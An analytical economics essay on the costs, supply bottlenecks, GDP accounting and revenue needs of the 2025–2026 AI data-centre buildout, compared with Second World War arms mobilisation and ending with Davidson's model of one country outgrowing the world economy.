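*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power at about $41 billion. Based on its figures for a smaller campus, about $28 billion of this pays for computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for substations and grid connections.

| Input | Does productivity grow slowly in the sector that supplies it? | What holds up expansion |
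|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No | Few companies can make the most advanced ones |
| Memory | No | Two companies dominate, and new factories take years |
| Transformers and substations | Probably | Long waits for equipment |
| Electricity | Mostly | Connections to the grid |
| Land | Supply is fixed | Few sites have enough power nearby |
| Permits | Yes | Official approval and local opposition |
| Construction | Yes | Shortages of workers |
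| Finance | Doesn't apply | Expected sales of AI services |

The slow sectors account for less than a third of the initial cost, and a smaller share of the yearly cost because buildings outlast chips. In its model of a typical gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI estimates yearly costs at 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for buildings. At those rates, the computing equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $6.7 billion a year, and the building and power works cost $1.7 billion. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion. If construction and electricity both doubled in price, the yearly cost of computing would rise by only about a quarter.

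Delays in getting power matter more than its price. A company with a campus full of chips and no electricity loses $6.7 billion a year on idle equipment, while paying five times the usual price for power would cost an extra $2.4 billion. Money can therefore relieve a power shortage as long as generators are for sale.

### How fast supply has grown

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt grows about 43% a year. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

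Connecting a site to the grid can take longer. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter, puts the wait at two to three years in 2024 and four to seven years in many of the main AI regions by 2026. This evidence is weak, and the waits seem hard to reconcile with record sites doubling in power every ten months. Both could be true if developers avoid the queues by moving to less crowded regions or generating their own electricity. Even so, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion, or 3%, because other companies were slow to hand over capacity (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

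AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, according to Epoch AI, but data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If AI's share is 3% now, three more doublings would take it to about a quarter of today's consumption. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of American data centres by 2032. Running continuously, they would use as much electricity as 155 million average American homes, more than the country has. Spare capacity can't supply that, so the power industry would have to expand quickly.

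Memory is also scarce. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note describes it as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, along with about 70% of the world's ordinary working memory. Memory makers can switch production from phones and laptops to AI, but beyond that they need new factories to increase supply.

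Demand for chips has outrun supply, which has pushed up computer prices. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that the price of computers and related equipment, after decades of decline, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Real investment in such equipment grew at a 37.4% rate, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Spending therefore rose at a rate of about 55%, and higher prices accounted for more than a quarter of the increase.

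Chip and memory makers' productivity rises quickly, so they are not stagnant in Baumol's sense. But they can't add factories as fast as AI companies can place orders. That could slow AI for several years, whereas a sector whose productivity never improved might limit it permanently.

### Why so much investment adds so little to GDP

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. These totals cover spending worldwide, and not all of it is for AI.

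*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Companies would have bought some of this anyway, and the part above the 2015–2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP. Epoch AI, which also counts only above-trend spending on computers, estimated 1.4% for the first quarter of 2026, twice the share before the boom.

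Furman estimates that the AI build-out has left GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, because of imports. When an American company buys a $4 million rack of AI servers from abroad, statisticians add $4 million to investment. They then subtract $4 million for imports, because GDP covers only what the country produces, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

Furman assumes imports supply about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction. At those rates, about $26.5 billion of a $41 billion campus comes from abroad, so only $14.5 billion adds to American GDP. Some of the imports have passed through several countries. Americans now import many computers from Mexico, and most of them contain Taiwanese chips, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas.

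GDP accounting subtracts imported AI equipment as an import but also adds it as investment, so the import figure alone can wrongly suggest that the economy would have grown faster without the equipment. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Analysts cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off that growth. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that AI investment added about as much to growth as AI imports subtracted.

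Imported equipment counts in the GDP of the countries that make it, so gross world product includes it. The net effect on American GDP does not measure strategic power, since an imported chip computes as fast as a domestic one. But imports leave American AI dependent on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and a war or an export ban could cut off that supply.

### Conflicting estimates for 2025

Published estimates of how much AI added to American growth in 2025 seem to contradict one another, but they measure different things.

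| Estimate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 percentage points | First half of 2025 | AI-related investment |
| 0.57 points, out of growth of 4.4% | Third quarter | Output of the computing infrastructure industry |
| Essentially all growth | Fourth quarter | Investment in AI infrastructure |

The first estimate, from the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, does not appear to subtract imports. If three-quarters of that investment was imported, the net contribution was about 0.3 points. The contribution was probably higher if the estimate includes software, because Americans write much of it.

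The second comes from Apricitas and covers what data centres produce, not what it costs to build them. The third comes from a March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. It is less dramatic than it sounds, because the economy hardly grew that quarter. The annual growth rate was 0.2% in the latest figures (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), so even a small contribution could have accounted for all of the growth.

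None of these estimates accounts for what builders and lenders would have done without AI. Furman tries to account for this in a simulation using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which is therefore probably the best guide to the effect on GDP. The simulation leaves out productivity gains from using AI and the quality gains that make Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound so much larger.

### What other industries gave up

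Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen during the boom, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell 13% after adjusting for costs. Baker cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them. He adds that most commentators blame AI spending for the bulk of a one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates, though he has doubts. Higher rates have hurt housebuilding, which fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter.

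So the AI industry has competed successfully with slow sectors for workers and money. It did so without the government order needed in the two-good economy, because private investors expect large profits later.

The same figures give less support to the idea of a closed production loop, which would need new factories for machinery, metals and electrical equipment. American factory construction fell 22% in a year, though AI is not the only cause, since many government-subsidised chip factories had recently been finished. Power construction rose by 6%, which is slow compared with the growth in AI's demand for electricity. For now, AI looks more like a very fast-growing source of demand for ordinary industry than part of an industrial system that reproduces itself.

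### Robots

The number of robots would have to grow quickly for the loop to close. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that robot output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type of robot.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
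| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The three-year average is close to the simple mean of these five figures, so we can infer little from it about robots that could do factory work. Robotic arms do most of that work now, and their output is growing slowest. Humanoids might eventually do more of it, but most buyers today want them for research or publicity.

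The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is roughly 30 times current humanoid output. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

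Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need accuracy to thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and they don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 builders and up to 120,000 staff. These estimates leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

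Even so, robot output would grow much faster than GDP, limited by gears and factory construction rather than consumer services. Whether robots will become capable enough to create that demand is far less certain than whether companies could make them.

### Where the money comes from

The owner of a data centre needs customers, and these might include restaurants and other businesses in sectors where productivity grows slowly. This ties private AI investment to those sectors even where they supply nothing to the data centre.

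Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of current earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in. Much of that cash already comes from ordinary businesses such as advertising, which earns Google and Meta most of their revenue. To invest more than their operations bring in, companies have to borrow or find partners.

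So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI infrastructure. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion of this pays for chips, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

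Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. That seems right for projects of this size, but they still need customers. The guarantees move part of the risk to suppliers such as Broadcom, which would also be hurt if AI sales disappointed.

Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February and was about $50 billion at the end of November, although Fortune reports that it had barely changed in two months.

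The build-out depends on growth like this continuing. Above-trend American spending, at 1.3% of GDP, comes to about $440 billion a year, which would buy nearly 11 gigawatts of new data centres at $41 billion a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital, so each year of construction adds about $90 billion to the annual revenue that investors need. That is nearly as much as Anthropic and OpenAI earn between them. Other companies sell AI too, and some of the new computers improve search engines and advertising, so the gap is smaller than this comparison suggests.

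By the same arithmetic, Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts would need about $1.6 trillion in revenue in 2032, or about 3.5% of GDP if nominal GDP grew 5% a year. Software is only about 2% of GDP, so AI that only replaced today's software couldn't earn that much from American customers. It would also have to do a good deal of work in other industries, where weak links would limit what customers were willing to pay.

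Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes Jessica and Jonathan Wachter's estimate of what companies must expect if their spending is rational. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by about 170% to justify the investment. In their moderate scenario, the sector grows from about 3% of GDP to 8%, and GDP in 2030 is about 5% higher as a result. These figures don't predict what will happen. Companies may be overbuilding because each fears losing the whole market to a rival.

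If investors lost confidence in AI, it would hurt the AI industry more than the wider economy. In Furman's simulation, the end of both the data-centre boom and the rise in AI share prices takes about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. He doesn't expect a recession from that alone. The same event could stop most new construction by AI companies that rely on borrowed money.

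### How much room is left

The table shows what share of GDP the build-out would need if its spending started at Furman's 2.5% and kept growing at different rates. It again assumes that GDP grows 5% a year before adjustment for inflation.

| Annual growth in spending | Share of GDP in 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 9% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 13% | 31% |
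| 84% | 7.7% | 24% | 72% |

The last row assumes that the four largest companies' recent growth continues. The 60% row matches a forecast by the analysts TrendForce. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that they expect nine American and Chinese companies to invest more than $1.5 trillion that year. At 60%, the build-out would exceed all of today's American private investment by 2031. Investment in American railways averaged 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and even the 30% row soon far exceeds that share.

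AI spending can keep outgrowing GDP at roughly its present pace for perhaps two to four more years. After that, either AI would have to make the economy grow much faster, or people would have to be willing to give up a great deal of other investment and consumption.

Computing power would keep growing even if AI spending only kept pace with GDP. If spending stayed at 2.5% of GDP, budgets would rise 5% a year. If a watt of capacity cost the same and did 43% more computing each year, companies could buy about 50% more new computing annually. If software efficiency also improved 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the effective compute they bought would nearly quadruple annually. Rising chip prices would lower these figures, and efficiency might improve more slowly once research budgets stopped growing so fast. But even with a cap on AI's share of GDP, computing would still grow faster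 than GDP, though more slowly than it would without the cap.

### If a state pays, or robots do the building

A government doesn't need to sell what its data centres produce. A programme the size of the American military budget, about $900 billion a year, would buy about 22 gigawatts annually at $41 billion a gigawatt. Taxpayers in slow sectors would still pay for it, but their taxes don't depend on how useful AI is to them.

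States can also remove some of the delays. The Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as the tightening constraints on American data centres. A government can overrule local objections or give data centres first claim on electricity, but it can't buy chips that haven't been made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. State money would therefore make AI development almost independent of revenue, but it would ease the limit set by chip production only as new factories are built, which takes years.

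If robots could do the work of electricians and builders, a shortage of these workers might disappear within a couple of years. A humanoid working almost around the clock puts in as many hours as four full-time employees, so fewer than 2 million could match the hours of America's roughly 8 million construction workers. That is about one year's output at the rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But robots wouldn't speed up permits or the delivery of ASML's machines to chip factories.

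A robot that could wire a substation could probably also repair a boiler or fit a kitchen, and people already spend a lot of money on that kind of work. AI companies would then have a large new source of revenue, and productivity would no longer grow slowly in some of the sectors behind the Baumol cap.

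## What wartime mobilisation shows

No government has yet devoted most of its economy to AI, but several devoted most of theirs to weapons during the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1944, the annual output of American aircraft factories rose about 70-fold by value and 64-fold by weight, more than doubling each year on average. American national product rose 52% over the same period (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

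Aircraft output therefore grew far faster than the economy, but the economy also grew quickly, by 52% in five years, or almost 9% a year. Other countries' records are a better test of whether strategic output can grow very rapidly while GDP hardly grows.

### Arms output and GDP in four countries

The economic historian Mark Harrison has collected figures for both munitions and GDP. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) reprints munitions estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an American war planner who valued every country's weapons at 1944 American prices. The GDP figures come from Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998). The Soviet GDP figures include a later correction for a spreadsheet error in the printed table, which Harrison explains in *Economics of WW2*. Munitions are in billions of 1944 dollars and GDP is in billions of 1990 dollars, so one can't be divided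 by the other.

| Country | Measure | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Change, 1940–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Munitions | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 3.1 times |
| | Real GDP | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | +9% |
| Germany | Munitions | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.8 times |
| | Real GDP | 387 | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | +13% |
| Soviet Union | Munitions | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 3.2 times |
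| | Real GDP | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | −13% |
| Japan | Munitions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 times |
| | Real GDP | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | −2% |

From 1941 to 1944, German GDP grew about 2% a year, much like a rich country's today, while munitions output nearly tripled. Britain's record from 1940 is similar. Japan's munitions output rose sixfold while its GDP stayed roughly flat. The Soviet Union is the most extreme case. By 1942 the German invasion had helped to cut its GDP by a third, yet the country was making more than twice as many munitions as in 1940.

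So strategic output can multiply while GDP stagnates or even collapses. These economies stagnated because of invasion, blockade and a shortage of spare workers, not because of the Baumol effect. Their governments also moved people into the fast-growing sector. The war is therefore a test of what a determined state can do, like the government that intervened in the two-good economy.

### Where the resources came from

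A country can multiply its arms output without any GDP growth by devoting a larger share of its production to arms. Raising that share from 2% to 50% of a constant GDP multiplies military resources 25-fold. By the growth identity, a sector expanding that fast would normally raise GDP, but it won't if the rest of the economy shrinks by as much.

In Britain, the military's share of national income rose from 15% in 1939 to 55% in 1943. Real GDP rose by about a quarter over those years, so the resources left for everything else fell by roughly a third.

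The Soviet Union gave up much more. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, estimates that between 1940 and 1942, measured at prewar prices, the output of the defence industry rose 3.7-fold, while civilian industry and farming each lost about 60% of their output and construction lost 70%. By 1943, household consumption per worker was perhaps three-fifths of its 1940 level. Food ran short across the country and millions starved.

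Idle workers and factories made mobilisation easier for some countries. Germany began rearming during the Depression, and from 1932 to 1938 its national product rose by almost three times as much as its military spending. The United States still had five million unemployed at the end of 1941, by Gropman's account, and was the only combatant whose consumers spent more during the war. But even there, most of the increase in military spending came from giving the military a larger share of national product. That share rose from about 2% in 1940 to 45% in 1944, while Harrison's estimate of real GDP rose only 1.6-fold.

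### Building and converting factories

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. A hundred days later, the military had ordered 343. Congress was still debating tax rules for new plants and limits on profits, and banks were reluctant to lend for factories that might have no customers after the war. The government eventually paid for most of the plants itself and hired companies to run them. By the end of the war it owned about 90% of the country's capacity to make aircraft.

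Manufacturers of other goods also switched to making aircraft parts. The car industry made more than half of the roughly 800,000 aircraft engines, and refrigerator companies made propellers. The switch required new tools and drawings. When Ford set up a plant to make Pratt & Whitney engines, its existing tools met only a tenth of the plant's needs. For the B-24 bomber, Ford's engineers replaced 7,500 incomplete and inconsistent drawings with more than 20,000 new ones that inexperienced workers could follow.

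The main bottleneck shifted from factories and machine tools to materials, and then to workers. Money and time relieved each shortage. Aluminium capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, and women came to make up about 40% of the aircraft workforce.

Many historians give much of the credit to the Controlled Materials Plan, an American system for rationing steel, copper and aluminium. Before the plan, officials had ranked contracts by priority, but so many gave their own contracts the top rank that the rank came to mean little. Under the plan, the military services and other agencies told the War Production Board how much metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and allotted each agency a share. Each agency divided its share among its contractors, who passed ration numbers down to their suppliers.

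Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue in *The Paradox of Planning* that the plan came too late to explain the surge in output. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when the government was already starting to cut munitions production. They think output surged when it did largely because factories ordered in 1940 and 1941 had taken that long to build, and that ordinary markets did much of the coordination. The Soviet record supports their doubts about central planning. Soviet arms output rose fastest in 1941 and 1942, when, according to Harrison, the administration was a shambles. Orderly planning returned only afterwards.

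If they are right, a government that wanted much more computing power or many more drones would not need a detailed plan for the whole economy. It could do a great deal by placing huge orders and paying for the factories, though it would still have to wait for builders to finish them, as Roosevelt did.

### Slack and learning on the production line

Plants can raise output by running machines longer, adding workers and floor space, or getting more from the same resources. Studies of wartime factories had long found that plants with more experience were more productive. But the military also sent more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so experience could have been a result of high productivity as well as a cause.

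In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants to separate the two. The method relies on changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, for example, orders tended to rise across bomber plants for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore predicted the demand on each production line from other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft.

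An extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, after adjusting for how intensively the plant used its capital. An earlier version of the study found that plants with slack responded by using more of their capacity, while plants already close to their limits had to find better methods. These plants moved from custom work to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried harder to keep workers from leaving or missing shifts. Their productivity gains were 60 to 100% larger than those of plants with more slack.

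Most of the growth in the number of aircraft still came from extra resources. After January 1942, hours worked and floor space each rose about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft built each month rose about 3.5-fold. That implies a productivity gain of roughly 35 to 40%. Measured by the weight of aircraft built, the gain was about 250%, because the average aircraft became much heavier. Longer shifts don't explain the gain, since plants used capital less intensively after the end of 1942.

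These records probably overstate the improvement, because they cover only the assembly of standard aircraft. Part of the factories' efficiency came from sending many planes to separate centres for the awkward changes that the front line needed. These centres accounted for between a quarter and half of all the labour. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

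The Soviet defence industry made larger gains. Between 1940 and 1942, its workforce grew from 1.8 million to 2.7 million, while output per worker rose 2.3-fold. Civilian industry became less productive over the same two years. Learning therefore helped most where governments concentrated their orders, and did not spread to the whole economy.

### What wartime GDP measures

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that real GDP means little for a war economy. The government fixed many prices and was the only buyer of bombers and tanks, so their prices reflected production costs rather than what anyone would freely have paid. Official price indexes also missed black-market sales and the declining quality of consumer goods, which made real consumption look higher than it was. Using a different price index, Higgs found that American consumption per person fell after 1941 and had not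 recovered by 1945. This is compatible with the rise in consumer spending since 1939 that Gropman reports if most of that rise came before the United States entered the war.

The American growth figures vary. Gropman gives a 52% rise in national product, while Harrison's GDP series shows a 72% rise over the same years. Soviet figures depend even more on which year's prices are used. By 1942, weapons cost a third less than in 1940 because factories made them in long runs, while food at farmers' markets cost more than five times as much. Soviet officials calculated that defence took 38% of national output at 1942 prices but 57% at prewar prices. As in the earlier examples with apples and brass, the sector whose prices fell looked much smaller at current prices.

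Higgs's objection weakens GDP as a measure of wartime prosperity, but it barely affects the argument that arms output can grow much faster than the economy, because planes and tanks can be counted without knowing their prices. Soviet factories made 8,200 combat aircraft in the second half of 1941 and 33,200 in 1944. If the official figures overstate American growth, as Higgs believed, arms output outgrew the rest of the economy by even more than those figures suggest.

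### What remained after the war

Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, found little support for the popular idea that wartime production shows how a crisis can make an economy permanently more productive. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew 3.25% a year from 1929 to 1941, fell 0.55% a year from 1941 to 1948, and grew only 1.49% a year over the next quarter-century. Other sectors did better in the 1940s, including shops, railways and power companies, which the government had kept short of capital during the war.

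Field argues that people had learned to make weapons that nobody needed in such quantities after the war. Production of most of these weapons ended with the war. Meanwhile, car makers had lost several years in which they could have improved at making cars. Some inventions were also useful only during wartime shortages, such as the wooden roof supports that builders used when they couldn't get steel.

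*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, a later paper in The Economic History Review, estimates a steeper fall of 1.4% a year over the whole period and 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. Ilzetzki's aircraft plants were becoming more productive in the same years. Both findings can be true if gains in the favoured plants were smaller than the losses from converting factories and disrupting everyone else's supplies.

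The wartime surge therefore added greatly to military power but little to later productivity. GDP can also fail to reflect a strategic change in this way, since even a forecaster with perfect data on the 1948 economy could not have worked out how many bombers it had built four years earlier. AI may add more to later productivity, because data centres and robots have many civilian uses, but a large stock of drones or missiles would probably add as little as the bombers did.

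### How far the analogy goes

The wartime surges started from a very small base. Before the war, American aircraft production was worth about a quarter as much as the country's tin can production. At their peak, military aircraft purchases equalled 10% of prewar GDP. An industry of that size could not repeat the 70-fold rise unless the economy became much larger or its products much cheaper.

Growth in munitions output slowed once the easy shift of resources into war production was over. By Goldsmith's estimates, American munitions output tripled in 1941 and more than quadrupled in 1942, then rose 90% in 1943 and only 11% in 1944. Some of this slowdown was deliberate, since the government had begun to cut orders. But British output was also flat in 1944, when more than half of national income was going to the war. Germany and Japan each raised the military share of national income to about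 three-quarters before their economies collapsed.

AI has more room than this suggests. American spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, so a government willing to spend half of GDP on them could buy 20 times as much at today's prices, if suppliers could deliver it. Chips also keep improving, so computing power could keep growing after its share of spending stopped rising. Productivity gains in aircraft plants were modest by comparison. The war is good evidence that reallocation can produce a few years of explosive growth. It gives little support to the closed production loop, which would have to keep expanding after the workers and factories available for conversion had run out.

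Governments could also draw on workers and machines that were easy to transfer to war production. A farmhand could learn to rivet a wing, and a car plant could make aircraft engines once it had new tools. Similarly, electronics and car factories could probably switch to making small drones and simple robots. But a government can't turn a car factory into a leading chip plant without equipment that only a few companies can make.

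Italy's experience shows how much a shortage of imported materials can matter. Its factories built 3,500 combat aircraft in 1941, more than Japan's. In 1942 Italian output fell to 2,800 while Japan's nearly doubled to 6,300. Italy's GDP was almost unchanged, but the military's share of it never rose above 23%. Harrison attributes the failure largely to the loss of imported coal, oil and other materials, which government control could not replace. Japan eventually suffered the same shortages. A country that lost its supply of foreign chips might find it just as hard to expand its AI programme, however large its economy.

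### Whether GDP or factories better predict arms output

Harrison argues that GDP decided the Second World War in the end. In its first years, Germany and Japan won enormous victories against richer opponents because their forces were better. After those victories failed to end the war, only the Allies could replace their losses. The Allied great powers had twice the GDP of the Axis ones in 1941 and about three times as much in 1944. Apart from the atomic bomb project, which might have failed, the western Allies relied on making more weapons rather than better ones.

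GDP was a worse guide to the munitions each country produced in a given year. In 1942 the Soviet Union had only about two-thirds of Germany's GDP, and each country put a little over 60% of its output into the war, so Germany had far more to spend. Yet Soviet factories made about a third more munitions by value, including 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200.

The main reason was that the Soviet Union spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. The Soviet government had also spread defence orders through civilian industry before the war, so many ordinary factories were ready to convert. Harrison (2000) adds that Soviet industry mobilised faster than German industry and supplied more weapons at every stage.

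The same distinction matters for the United States and China. At market exchange rates, China's GDP is roughly two-thirds of America's, but its manufacturers produce over 50% more than American ones. Chinese yards build about half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build about 0.1%. In a long war, China could probably replace ships and drones faster than one would expect from its GDP. Its advantage would be smaller in weapons that need the most advanced chips or jet engines.

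In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that the United States could run out of some long-range missiles in the first week of a war over Taiwan. A new missile plant takes years to build, so existing stockpiles and production lines may matter more in a short war than GDP or total manufacturing output.

Neither GDP nor the size of the manufacturing sector would have predicted which side made more shells during the war in Ukraine. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. The western countries had more than 20 times Russia's GDP at market exchange rates, and their manufacturing sectors were also many times larger. But Russia had kept old Soviet shell factories and was running them around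 the clock, whereas western governments had let most of theirs close and were slow to place long-term orders. The US Army raised its output of 155-millimetre shells from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to 40,000 in 2025, still far below its target of 100,000.

Ukraine's drones are the closest modern equivalent to the arms surges of the 1940s. The country's GDP fell by more than a quarter in 2022 and was still about a fifth below its prewar level in 2024. The government says drone production rose over the same two years from a few thousand to about 2 million. Most were small and cheap, and many of their parts came from Chinese factories. At $500 each, 2 million drones would cost $1 billion, or about half a percent of Ukraine's GDP. The drones changed how both armies fought, but even a tenfold increase in their number would have been hard to notice in Ukraine's growth figures.

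## Whether a narrow lead can give a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead large enough for complete world domination. Millions of drones changed the fighting in Ukraine without giving either army a quick victory, and world domination would take far more. AI might give a country or company such a lead in three ways. Its weapons or hacking tools might be too good for rivals to resist. Its AI might speed up its own research so much that rivals fell further behind every month. Or its economy might grow until all others were negligible by comparison.

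Only the economic route needs fast growth. Weapons and research programmes cost money, but a small share of GDP can pay for them.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson explores the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. A country taking this route wouldn't have to attack anyone or break international norms. Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, including the possibility that rivals would use force to stop that country.

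When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson argues that AI able to do all work, including physical work, would end this. A country could turn its output into more labour by building robots and chips, and the extra labour would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

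Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), so no real economy could follow the curve to its end.

Suppose the world consists of two trading blocs that don't trade with each other. One starts with 60% of world output and grows 6% a year at first, while the other starts with 40% and grows 4%.

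| Year | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc reaches every level of output eight years and four months after the larger bloc does. But by year 15 the larger bloc doubles its output in only ten months, so the same delay matters far more than it did at the start.

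The relevant unit is the bloc because countries can trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow America's. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that. Davidson thinks the United States could also reach that share alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. (A quarter can't rise eightfold, so he presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* also draws on the Industrial Revolution, asking whether AI will separate leading countries from the rest as industrialisation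 did.

Britain is a less encouraging example than this suggests. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that its share of world output peaked at about 9% around 1870. The United States, which had copied many British methods, overtook it soon afterwards.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a complete break would cut output to a third of its previous level on both sides. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still be ahead afterward. If its output later doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

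The result depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. If America started with 60% of world output and lost two-thirds of its own while the rest of the world lost only a third, America's share would fall to 43%, behind the rest of the world's 57%.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals could copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques that American companies had developed, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's workers and factories are there. If American AI taught German workers to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that would have raised American GDP. A country trying to dominate the world economy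 might therefore grow more slowly at first than one only trying to get rich.

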